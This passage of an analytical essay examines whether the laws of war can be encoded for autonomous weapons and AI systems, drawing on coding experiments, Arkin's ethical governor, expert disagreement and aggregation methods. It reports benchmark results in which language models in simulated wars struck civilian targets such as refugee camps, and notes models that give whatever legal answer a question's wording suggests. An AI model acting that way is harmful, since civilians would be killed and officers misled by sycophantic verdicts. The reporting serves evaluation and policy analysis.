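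The experiment is weak evidence for premise (2), because the students had no legal training and so were not competent experts on traffic law. Some of them might have rewritten their programs after talking to a traffic judge. The experiment is better evidence that coders have to make legal decisions even when a law looks purely numerical. Many of the students were unhappy with the result. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, only one said yes, and she wanted a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

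Hartzog and colleagues think the trouble is that lawmakers wrote such laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and officers would be lenient. An algorithm removes the expense, and someone must make every decision about context beforehand. These decisions can easily go unnoticed. According to Robohub, Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion of the experiment, said that the tax software TurboTax already contains many such decisions and that the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

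### Three lawyers and one copyright act

Legal training and discussion should reduce the differences. In late 2020, researchers in Australia asked three legally trained assistants to turn parts of the country's Copyright Act into code. The programming language could represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and it let the coder rank one rule above another. If two applicable rules conflicted and the coder had not ranked them, the program reached no conclusion, so these coders needed priority orderings too.

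In the first week, the three assistants coded four exceptions to copyright, including one for research or study, without communicating. In the second week, they coded three other provisions after a two-hour meeting to agree on the main terms. The researchers measured how similar each pair of programs was by dividing the number of terms or rules the two coders shared by the average number they used. They repeated the measurement after standardising names, tenses and layout, and correcting rules that would not run.

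| | Shared terms | Shared rules | Shared terms after tidying | Shared rules after tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no discussion | 4.3% | 0% | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2, terms agreed beforehand | 57.6% | 1.0% | 84.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on terms thus improved the match between the coders' rules much less than the match between their terms. Even after the tidying, fewer than two fifths of the rules matched. Because there were only three coders and the provisions changed each week, nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

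The percentages also exaggerate the legal disagreement, because coders can express the same law in different ways. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule while another writes separate rules for A and B, and the two programs would give the same verdicts. When assistants coded a right that does not apply to computer programs, one built the exclusion into a single rule and another wrote three rules, two of them for the exception, and both versions were technically sound.

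Other differences could affect a verdict. One coder treated "research or study" as one condition, although an Australian court had considered the two activities separately. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. "Shall" normally creates a duty, but one of the three coders included the matters without any obligation. The coders did not try to define many vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", and left a note that a human would have to interpret them.

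A large rule set would multiply these problems. Anecdotally, a skilled coder manages four or five pages of legal text a day, so an army would need a team, whose members would have to reconcile their readings of the law. A coding mistake would also affect more decisions than a single adviser's mistake. Australia's automated system for recovering welfare overpayments contained unintended legal errors, and the government demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The resulting class action settled for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

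### A governor for armed robots

The best-known attempt to encode the laws of war is much older than current language models. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin described it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought machines might obey the law more consistently than soldiers, partly because they feel no anger or fear. His design included an ethical governor, a program that stands between a robot's ordinary control system and its weapons. He named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines from running too fast.

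The governor works in stages whenever the control system proposes to use lethal force.

1. It converts sensor readings and other information into statements, such as "the target is an enemy fighter" or "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It compares the proposed action with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
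3. It looks for an obligation to use force, for example a mission order to destroy a certain kind of target. If no obligation applies, the robot may not fire, even though nothing prohibits it.
4. It then searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target while doing as little harm to civilians as possible. The harm must stay within what the target's military necessity allows. If no combination qualifies, the robot holds fire.

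The condition that the second and third stages check can be written as

permission to fire ⇔ (the action respects every prohibition) ∧ (at least one obligation applies).

This formula is more restrictive than IHL in one respect. Since IHL never obliges soldiers to kill, the obligations in the third stage have to come from the army's own orders. The list of prohibitions also includes policy. Arkin and his colleagues based one simulation on a 2006 incident in which an American drone filmed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral in Afghanistan. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. American forces had reportedly held fire for the same reason under their rules of engagement, but IHL has no general rule protecting fighters in a cemetery.

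To see where the disputed terms enter the decision, suppose a drone with a governor has orders to destroy command posts and finds the brigade headquarters in the apartment block. Its software estimates a 97 per cent probability that the staff is inside, and the army requires 95. The drone carries a large bomb, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the headquarters and five expected civilian deaths, and a small one, with a 40 per cent chance and two expected deaths. If the army requires at least a 70 per cent chance of success and allows up to four expected deaths for a target of this importance, the drone holds fire. If the army allows six deaths, the drone drops the large bomb. If the limit stays at four but the army accepts a 40 per cent chance of success, the drone drops the small one.

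| Disputed matter | What the governor uses | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is lawful | A label from the recognition software and a required level of confidence | Input and threshold |
| Which prohibitions and obligations apply | A list that people write before the mission | Human decision |
| How valuable the target is | A level of military necessity that people set beforehand | Human decision, then an input |
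| How many civilians will die | An estimate for each weapon and release position | Input |
| How many deaths are excessive | A limit for each level of necessity | Threshold |

The governor's calculations do not settle these matters, because they require the answers as inputs. A prohibition on attacking civilians who take no direct part in hostilities is easy to put on the list, but the electrician's case is difficult at the first stage, where someone has to decide which facts make the statement "he is taking a direct part" true on his free days.

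The search in the fourth stage also considers only the drone's own weapons. It can compare one bomb with another but not with an infantry raid, so it doesn't address the choice between residents' lives and soldiers' lives, which somebody already made by sending the drone. Arkin's design also let people intervene later. An operator could always stop the robot from firing, but two people had to authorise any override of its refusal to fire.

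Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers published a later design in *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). The paper sets out the legal tests a targeting decision must pass and the variables each test needs, and arranges them in a control framework for a hypothetical device. The framework makes the law's structure more explicit than Arkin's list of constraints does.

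The disputed matters still divide in much the same way. The target's status and the expected harm are inputs. The advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, which no sensor can detect, so a human has to supply at least the aims from which the device calculates the advantage. "Excessive" remains a threshold. The framework could run a test for direct participation written by Melzer or one written by Schmitt. Engineers could therefore replace a disputed definition without rebuilding the device, but they would still have to choose which definition to install.

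### Three difficulties in following rules

Perhaps these designs need so many human decisions only because the machines cannot understand the law. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) examines what it would take for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to understand it. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, describes three difficulties that people usually overcome without noticing.

The *heterogeneity problem* is that laws differ greatly in kind. Some permit and others restrict, and they range from concrete, like computer commands, to abstract, like moral rules. A computer command ties one specific action to one specific condition, and an operating system may need about 100 million lines of such commands. A moral rule such as the one against harming people applies in war, in sport and between siblings. A machine therefore has to handle both very concrete and very abstract rules, and determine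 how they bear on each other.

The *semantic problem* comes from ordinary language. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that this rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and very permissive if it is low. People also leave much unsaid. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who is not physically harming him, and he finds even this version hard to make precise.

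His *global reasoning problem* is that people seldom apply a legal rule by itself. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid soldiers to kill enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which a reader could hardly guess from the words. Rules can also work against each other. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. The law did not prohibit these attacks, though the vehicles were arguably doing what the protection is meant to encourage.

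Schieman does not rule out machines overcoming these difficulties, since human brains evidently have. But his account shows that understanding would not be enough to settle a set of rules. Melzer and Schmitt can both handle abstract rules, ordinary language and the relations between treaties. A machine with the same abilities might still have to choose between their conflicting readings.

### Complying without following

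Schieman then considers the objection that commanders may not care whether a machine follows rules in any deep sense, as long as it acts as the law requires. Engineers could train a network on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks without ever writing the rules. Danaher gives the same answer to the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified. Schieman has some sympathy with the objection and accepts that wars might go considerably better if such machines worked.

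He argues that a machine would not learn from examples that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn something very similar, such as that attacking civilians is illegal other things being equal, and nobody could tell which rule it had learned by inspecting the network. The difference would show only in a case unlike the examples. He also worries that networks do badly on cases outside the range of those they have seen, though they do well on cases within it.

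The second worry depends on the state of the technology. Schieman wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT and acknowledged that larger networks might gain new abilities. The first worry is harder to dismiss, because a network's record on past cases can never cover every future one. Explicit rules have an advantage here, since a reviewer can read them and find a missing exception before anyone dies. But this advantage is limited, as the students' programs all consisted of explicit rules and still gave very different results.

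### Three language models in a simulated war

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, including treaties, manuals and arguments about both. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets. He chose these companies because all three had contracts with the US Department of Defense, but he used versions of the models not adapted for military work.

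In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Another prompted model summarised the results before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of the three models. He set ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and otherwise kept the scenario the same.

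The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a power station. Drinkall measured

- the average number of civilian targets attacked in a simulation;
- the average number of dual-use targets attacked;
- the average number of civilian deaths to expect from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target;
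- the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each simulation, again averaged.

All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and its strikes on civilian or dual-use targets had 28.4 expected deaths each. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes, and the equivalent figure for expected deaths was 17.6. Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions, about 1.4 per cent for LLaMA-3.1 if the six countries took all 252 actions available in a simulation, but the law does not permit even a few attacks on refugee camps. Across the simulations, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

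The models' civilian strikes violated law that nobody disputes, so they are not a case of expert disagreement. The rise in expected deaths is harder to assess, because a commander may accept more civilian harm when more is at stake, and the later turns may have seemed more desperate. A written limit would have prevented the tolerance for civilian harm from changing without anyone deciding that it should.

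Drinkall concludes that an army choosing between such models is making a choice about legal and moral risk. He does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. His figures apply to the three models he tested. Their developers have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have published results for those on his benchmark.

Drinkall also discusses a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models plainly unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. He thinks such tests are helpful but may not be sufficient, because a model that refuses to bomb a hospital on command might still choose troubling targets over a series of decisions. These tests also leave out cases where experts disagree about whether the order is unlawful.

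### How the benchmark settles disputed questions

Drinkall had to settle several of those questions himself to score the models. His list classes a commercial airport as civilian and a port as dual-use. But an airport can be a military objective if the enemy's air force uses it. The list includes strikes on a military command bunker and a residential city, but none on an army headquarters on the ground floor of an apartment block.

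The expected deaths are also conventions. For each type of civilian or dual-use target, Drinkall averaged the deaths in three attacks from the last ten years, taken from a database of armed conflict. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential city as 221. He warns that the figures don't account for the time of day, warnings or how crowded the place is, and should be used only to compare models.

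Even in comparisons between models, a higher average number of expected deaths per strike doesn't necessarily mean more unlawful attacks. A model that bombs one residential city and nine bridges averages 26.6 expected deaths per strike, while one that bombs ten railway stations averages 30, though it may not have attacked any unlawful targets. Drinkall's separate count of civilian strikes distinguishes the two cases.

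The benchmark assigns no death toll to strikes on military targets. One of these targets is a weapons factory, where the workers are generally civilians, so a model could bomb factories full of workers without affecting its score for civilian harm. Both targets in the proportionality experiment were also military, so the benchmark would record no civilian harm from an attack on either.

Any benchmark needs conventions like these, and Drinkall publishes his. Another researcher could reclassify the airport or give the factory a toll of 20, run the same simulations, and perhaps get a different ranking of the models.

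### When the wording changes the answer

A model could also give legal advice while a human chooses the target. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, and suggested that courts might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. Researchers have since tested how consistent such models' answers are.

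Jonathan Choi, an American law professor, found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that large language models' interpretations were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the question and also depended on how the researcher processed the output and how the developer had trained the model. He warned that a judge who wanted a particular result could try different versions until one produced it. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues also found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different interpretation. The models' answers matched those of ordinary people only weakly or moderately.

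An army could check this in the electrician's case by asking a model both whether the enemy may attack him on his free days and whether he is protected from attack on those days. A consistent model must answer yes to exactly one question. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests may answer yes to both, so that the officer's wording in effect decides the verdict.

This kind of instability differs from disagreement between experts. Melzer and Schmitt would disagree with each other, but each would give substantially the same answer to both questions. The studies of language models examined ordinary meaning in American law, not war, and used models available by 2025. Later models may be more consistent. But even a perfectly consistent model would only give the same reading of Article 51(3) every time, and someone would still have to decide whether that reading was right.

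### Whose answers a model learns

Engineers can train a model without writing down a definition of direct participation, but the disagreement over that definition still enters through the training material. Texts about the laws of war include the ICRC's guidance, Schmitt's criticism of it and the American manual, which contain conflicting views on civilians who fight repeatedly. How often a view appears in those texts depends on who publishes most, which is a poor measure of legal authority.

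Suppose engineers instead train a model on labelled cases, one of which is the part-time bomb-maker at his workbench on Tuesday evening. Ten lawyers review the case, and six say he may not be attacked while he works. The engineers could record the majority's answer, but the model would then learn that he is protected, with no trace of the four dissents. They could record a 40 per cent probability that he is a lawful target, but the machine would then need a threshold for acting on it. Or they could use one lawyer's labels throughout, which would make the model more consistent but would adopt that lawyer's view of the law.

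Developers also commonly adjust a trained model by having people grade its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Choi found that this training can move a model's interpretations substantially away from ordinary usage. For the laws of war, much would depend on who the graders were. In the Israeli experiment on targeted killings, hawks were far more likely than doves to approve the same plan. A company that recruited mostly hawks as graders would probably produce a more permissive model than one that recruited mostly doves, even if both gave their graders the same written rule.

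The final test of the model has the same difficulty, because it needs an answer key. Suppose the test asks about the bomb-maker on each of his three days, and he will probably use the bomb soon and nearby. A model that reproduces the ICRC's guidance perfectly would score three out of three if Melzer wrote the key, but one out of three if Schmitt did, because the two men agree only about Friday.

Even technical settings can decide a disputed question. For example, a model might have to learn a single limit on civilian deaths from the officers' answers about the headquarters in the proportionality experiment. Its engineers would have to choose a measure of error for it to minimise. If they chose the average absolute error, the best prediction would be the median answer, which was 50 deaths. If they chose the average squared error, a very common choice, it would be the mean, which was 11,448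 because one officer had answered roughly a million.

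## Ways of fixing one rule set without agreement

An engineer can turn the officers' many limits into one by taking the median or the mean, without persuading any of them. If experts generally accepted such a procedure, the people writing a rule set could follow it without imposing their own views. Premise (4) of the argument from disagreement is that no generally accepted procedure exists. The main candidates are encoding only what experts agree on, voting, weighting conflicting views by how likely each is to be right, adopting the strictest view, and letting each state decide for its own forces.

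### Encoding only what experts agree on

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson want machines to follow principles that ethicists agree on, and argue in *GenEth* (2014) that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. The Andersons expect agreement in fields such as health care and assisted driving, partly because people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how to treat one another. That reason is weaker in war, where a machine acts for one group of people against another.

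Their project's website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps: find cases on which people agree, work out which features and duties matter in them, derive a principle that balances the duties, and install it. The program GenEth helps with this. Its main example is whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. Ethicists score how far each option satisfies or violates each duty and say which option is better. The program then searches for a principle that gives all of their verdicts and none of the opposite ones.

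After four cases, the program prefers one option to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it scores at least 1 point better on staying in lane;
- it scores at least 1 point better on preventing a collision;
- it is at most 1 point worse on staying in lane, at most 1 worse on respecting the driver's autonomy, and at most 3 worse on preventing imminent harm to people.

Anderson and Anderson also describe a case in which a pedestrian is in front of the car and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake. The ethicists say the car should take over. But leaving the driver in control scores 2 points better on autonomy, the same on staying in lane and only 2 worse on imminent harm, so it meets the principle's last condition. Taking over meets none of the conditions. A car that used the four-case principle would therefore let the driver hit the pedestrian. Anderson and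 Anderson treat such verdicts on untested cases as provisional, and entering this case would correct the verdict. Even so, a principle can fit every case agreed so far and then give a verdict that the ethicists reject.

The Tallinn Manual applies a similar method to rules instead of cases. A centre in Estonia that NATO has accredited, but does not run, invited independent experts to restate the international law on cyber operations. As Schmitt explains in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, no rule went into the book unless every expert accepted its wording, and the commentary sets out the disagreements about what the rules mean. Just Security describes five labels for these disagreements:

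- a roughly even split;
- a clear majority and minority;
- a view that only "a few" experts held, meaning one or two;
- a reasonable position, usually a state's, that none of the experts shared;
- law that is clearly unsettled.

Unanimity tends to produce broad rules. Rule 2 gives a state sovereign authority over the cyber infrastructure, people and activities in its territory, subject to its international obligations, which Just Security calls "hardly a normative epiphany". Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the method used may violate it, and the experts disagreed about some methods, according to The Cipher Brief. They also disagreed about Estonia's "digital embassies", which store backups of government data in other countries. If a hostile state tampers with the backups and disrupts the work of Estonia's government, most of the experts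 would say that this violates Estonian sovereignty. A few would disagree, because the operation did not occur or take effect on Estonian territory or on a sovereign platform, such as a warship. A programmer could encode a general ban on violating sovereignty and still not know whether it covers those servers.

*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the manuals as useful for mapping both the consensus and the likely disagreements. The article discusses their use to governments, but designers of a rule set could also use them by encoding the unanimous rules and having the machine refer any case involving a recorded disagreement to a person.

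### How much the experts agree on

Formosa and Ryan write in *Making Moral Machines* that there is already a broad, though not universal, consensus around the rules of war. That is a fair description of the rules' wording, but not of the verdicts people reach when they apply them. In the proportionality experiment, academics and officers were asked about an attack on a headquarters. Among those who gave a limit, the published figures guarantee the same verdict from three quarters of each group only when the expected death toll is at most 30 or more than 500.

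The size of the agreed core also depends on how many experts are in the group and who they are. Nineteen experts prepared the second edition of the Tallinn Manual. If each member of a group that size accepted the prevailing answer to 95 per cent of questions, independently of the others, all 19 would agree on only about 38 per cent of the questions. A group of five would agree on about 77 per cent. Real dissenters tend to object to the same hard questions, so a real core would be larger than this, but adding one determined sceptic could shrink it a good deal.

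Experts who agree can still be wrong. The Dutch government invited more than 50 states and international organisations to comment on the Tallinn drafts, and Just Security reports that the experts rewrote much of a chapter because an American official found a basic error.

Someone also has to decide that a case lies outside the core. Anderson and Anderson make an exception for "genuine" disagreement, and the Tallinn experts recorded "reasonable" positions, so both methods require somebody to judge which dissent counts. A lawyer who thinks the ICRC's guidance is plainly right about part-time fighters may see no reason to refer the electrician's case to anyone. On the battlefield, the machine has to detect disputed cases. Engineers could give it a list of warning signs, such as an armed man in civilian clothes who is not firing, but a case with none of those signs might still divide the experts,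 as Fuller's memorial truck did.

Referral may also be impossible. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons' system cannot resolve cases where ethicists disagree, and that not making a choice is itself a choice. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a driverless car that cannot stop in time and must hit one person or another before anyone could advise it. In war the enemy may jam the radio link. A machine that holds fire whenever it loses contact is applying a fixed rule to every disputed case that arises then, and an enemy who knows the rule has a good reason to jam the link.

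Hooker and Kim would test whether the reasons for an action are consistent, instead of relying on experts' intuitions. A thief who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails their test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone with that reason stole one. The test is less useful for choosing between two serious readings of a treaty. An army could consistently want every army either to attack part-time guards on their free days or to spare them.

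The agreed core is most useful when there is time to ask and waiting does little harm. The brigade staff may stay in the apartment block for two days, so a machine could refer the attack to a human tonight and act tomorrow. A ship's missile defences have only seconds to respond, but before switching them on, the ship's officers can judge whether anything in the surrounding sea is likely to raise a disputed question.

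### Putting the question to a vote

A vote among an odd number of people always produces an answer, and it may be a good one. If three lawyers are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Problems arise when a verdict depends on more than one question. Suppose a drone could strike the electrician on a free day as he drives to a repair job, and the strike would probably also kill a passenger. The attack is lawful only if he is taking a direct part in hostilities and the expected harm to the passenger is not excessive. Three lawyers give their opinions.

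| | Is he taking a direct part? | Is the expected harm not excessive? | Is the attack lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Third lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each lawyer's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Two of the three think he is taking part, two think the harm is not excessive, and two think the attack is unlawful.

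Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this is not a defect of majority voting alone. They considered procedures that turn individual opinions on linked questions like these into a complete set of group opinions. They proved that none of these procedures can always give consistent results if it also meets three conditions:

- it accepts any combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete and consistent;
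- it treats all the voters alike;
- it decides every question in the same way, by looking only at the voters' answers to that question.

A panel can escape the result by giving up the last condition. If it votes on the two legal questions and derives the verdict from the answers, the drone may attack, but if it votes only on the verdict, the drone may not. Lawyers who want the attack to go ahead will prefer the first method and their opponents the second, so they will disagree about how to vote as much as they disagree about the case.

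A rule set fits the first kind of ballot, because programmers encode separate tests for separate conditions. But when there are more conditions, the program can permit an attack that every lawyer thinks is unlawful. Suppose the three lawyers also have to say whether the attackers have taken all feasible precautions, and each lawyer answers no to a different one of the three questions. Every question then gets two votes for yes, so the program permits the attack.

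Voting on each question also rewards insincerity. In the table, the second lawyer wants to stop the attack because of the harm to the passenger. If he pretends to believe the electrician is not taking part, that question gets two no votes and the drone holds fire.

Voting on verdicts avoids the strange result but produces no rules. The panel would have to vote in advance on every case the machine might meet, or engineers would have to train the machine to imitate past votes. The outcome of either kind of ballot also depends on who may vote. A larger panel of American officers, who set higher limits on civilian deaths, could outvote an equally expert panel from elsewhere.

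### Weighing the theories by how likely they are

A vote ignores how much each side thinks is at stake. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), Kyle Bogosian argued that, because moral philosophers disagree so widely, engineers should build machines that are uncertain about morality. Such a machine has several moral theories, each with a credence (a probability that it is right), and combines their assessments of every option. Bogosian drew on the work of the philosopher William MacAskill, who later set out the approach with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

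In the simplest version, each theory scores each option according to how strong a case there is for choosing it. The machine multiplies the scores by the credences, adds them up and chooses the option with the highest total:

total for an option = *p*₁ × (score under theory 1) + *p*₂ × (score under theory 2) + …

Suppose again that bombing the headquarters would kill five residents and raiding it would kill three soldiers. A soldiers-first theory counts each soldier's death as −5 and each resident's as −1. A civilians-first theory does the reverse. The designers have 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second.

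| | Credence | Bomb | Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers first | 60% | −5 | −15 |
| Civilians first | 40% | −25 | −3 |
| **Total** | | **−13** | **−10.2** |

The machine recommends the raid, although the designers think the soldiers-first theory is more likely to be right. The method's attraction is that the civilians-first theory can prevail with less than half of the credence, because under that theory a great deal is at stake in the choice.

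Another programmer might write the civilians-first theory at half the scale, with −2.5 for each resident and −0.5 for each soldier.

| | Credence | Bomb | Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers first | 60% | −5 | −15 |
| Civilians first, on half the scale | 40% | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| **Total** | | **−8** | **−9.6** |

The machine now recommends the bomb. The two versions are equivalent to a person who holds the civilians-first theory, since in both a resident's death is five times as bad as a soldier's and the raid is the better choice. The scale matters only when that theory is compared with the other one, and neither theory includes a way to convert between their scales.

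MacAskill and his co-authors recognise this problem. They recommend a remedy for cases where nobody can compare two theories' scales directly, which is to stretch or shrink each scale until both theories' scores for the available options have the same variance, a statistical measure of spread. With only two options, this gives both theories equally strong preferences. The machine then follows the theory to which the designers give 60 per cent credence and chooses the bomb, whichever scale the programmers used.

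But the result can depend on which options a programmer lists. Suppose the attackers could also hold fire, and that this would cost 13 soldiers' lives later in the battle. Holding fire scores −65 under the soldiers-first theory and −13 under the civilians-first theory. After the adjustment, the raid scores 0.78, the bomb 0.03 and holding fire −0.81. Adding this option changes the choice from the bomb to the raid, even though the option itself comes last. Holding fire scores so badly under the soldiers-first theory that it spreads out that theory's scores, so scaling them down to the standard variance shrinks the gap between the bomb and the raid.

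For theories that only rank options, *Moral Uncertainty* recommends a points system called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option it beats. In this example, the winning option switches from the bomb to the raid in the same way.

The designers also need a source for their credences. On the original scale, the machine would choose the bomb if they had more than about 69 per cent credence in the soldiers-first theory, so a modest change of opinion would reverse the verdict. They could survey philosophers, officers or the public, but would probably get different numbers from each. They would also have to decide how to treat absolute theories. If one theory holds that killing a civilian is infinitely bad, even a tiny credence in it would rule out the bomb.

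The method is best suited to choosing among clearly lawful options. If it could also override the law, enough credence in a ruthless moral theory could justify attacking a refugee camp.

### Adopting the strictest view

A cautious designer could avoid this arithmetic by forbidding any attack that at least one competent expert considers unlawful. The reason for caution is that killing is irreversible and attackers can often strike later. IHL also permits soldiers to kill without requiring it, so a machine that follows the strictest reading of every limit should never carry out an attack that a competent lawyer would condemn. Formosa and Ryan describe a similar preference in Arkin's design for armed robots, where one component adjusts the robot's constraints based on past results but can only tighten them.

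Some respondents in the proportionality experiment would accept no civilian deaths at all, so following the strictest view literally would stop almost every attack near civilians. A state under invasion is unlikely to adopt that rule. If designers exclude such experts as unreasonable, they have to say how strict a reasonable expert can be.

A subtler difficulty is that a reading may be strict in the protection it gives one group and dangerous for another.

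| Strict reading | Whom it protects | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|
| A part-time bomb-maker is a civilian while he works at his bench | The bomb-maker and his neighbours | People on the road where he plants the bomb |
| Voluntary human shields keep their full protection | The shields | People near targets that the enemy shields next |
| Any doubt about a person means holding fire | Civilians who approach a checkpoint | Soldiers and other civilians at the checkpoint |
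| Attackers must always give a warning | The residents of the building | Soldiers whom the defenders then ambush |

Suppose a drone finds the part-time bomb-maker alone in his workshop on Tuesday evening and holds fire. On Friday night he buries the bomb, and on Saturday morning a bus sets it off before a convoy arrives. The passengers are also civilians, and they took no part in the war. The drone's designers could reply that the bomb-maker killed them, not the drone, and that nobody was certain on Tuesday that he would plant the bomb. That is a serious moral argument, but it relies on a distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which consequentialists reject. The strict default is therefore not neutral between the experts.

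Holding fire may break the law, because an occupying army has a duty to maintain public order and safety. If gunmen attack a crowded market in occupied territory and a machine holds fire because one expert doubts its authority to intervene, the army could be in breach of that duty. A designer would have to choose between the strictest reading of the limits on force and the strictest reading of the duty to protect.

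The default makes most sense when delay is cheap and few people depend on the attack, much as Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggested for proportionality.

### Letting each state decide

According to Schmitt, the Tallinn experts all thought that states make international law and interpret it authoritatively. If so, each state could encode its own reading for its own forces. States already do something similar in their manuals and rules of engagement, and they are legally responsible for what their forces do. An officer who disagrees with the manual can still accept that the government was entitled to decide. Officers and officials would probably find this the least strange of all the procedures.

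This method does not produce a single rule set, however. If two allied states fly drones over the same town, one might follow the ICRC's guidance and the other the American manual. On the electrician's free days, the first drone would treat him as a protected civilian, while the second might treat his regular shifts as a pattern of participation and attack him. He has no vote in either country, and his own state may have a third reading. If the war spreads to the attackers' territory, his state's machines will apply that reading to the attackers' part-time guards.

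Allies have long had to deal with such differences. In coalition air campaigns, a contingent often has an officer who can refuse a target that its own government would not allow, a power known as the red card. Another ally may then take the mission. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows its parties to fight alongside states that still use these weapons, but forbids them to use the weapons themselves. Under the rules of international responsibility, however, a state that knowingly helps an ally commit an act that would be unlawful for both of them can share responsibility for it.

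Machines make the arrangement harder. Suppose the first ally's software marks a man as a direct participant and sends his position to the second ally's drone. If the two states define participation differently, the label is useless at best, and it could lead the drone to attack someone its own state's rules protect. The drone needs the facts behind the label, such as where the man was, what he carried and when he was last on duty, so that it can apply its own state's test. To share data this way, the allies must also reveal to each other definitions and thresholds that they may prefer to keep secret.

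The allies could instead give every shared machine the stricter answer to each question. Suppose one ally protects part-time guards from attack on their free days but does not require its forces to choose the least harmful of several similar targets, and the other ally does the opposite. The shared machine would have to follow both restrictions. Its rules would be stricter than either army's, and neither government would have chosen them as a whole.

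### Who decides what is lawful inside a state

A state may also have to share its authority with the company that makes the model. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense approached the AI company Anthropic about putting its Claude models on an internal platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, and that the department asked for wording that would permit "all lawful uses".

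In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites a court opinion. Anthropic refused in February. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

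Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made the case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. A government can add that, unlike a software company, it answers to voters and courts for the wars it fights.

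The phrase "any lawful use" is weak because experts disagree about which uses are lawful. A department that agreed with Jensen about human judgement could regard a use of the model as lawful even if the ICRC would condemn it, and the contract would permit that use. Anthropic's restriction avoided this problem by naming the forbidden use, though it would also have ruled out autonomous weapons that many lawyers consider lawful.

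OpenAI accepted different terms, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. They permit all lawful purposes, but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also keeps the models in the cloud and runs its own safety systems, so that it can check for itself whether the department is respecting the limits. The company claims that the contract locks in the current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not appear to do so. If they are right, a change in the law, or in the policy that the department itself writes, could narrow the restriction.

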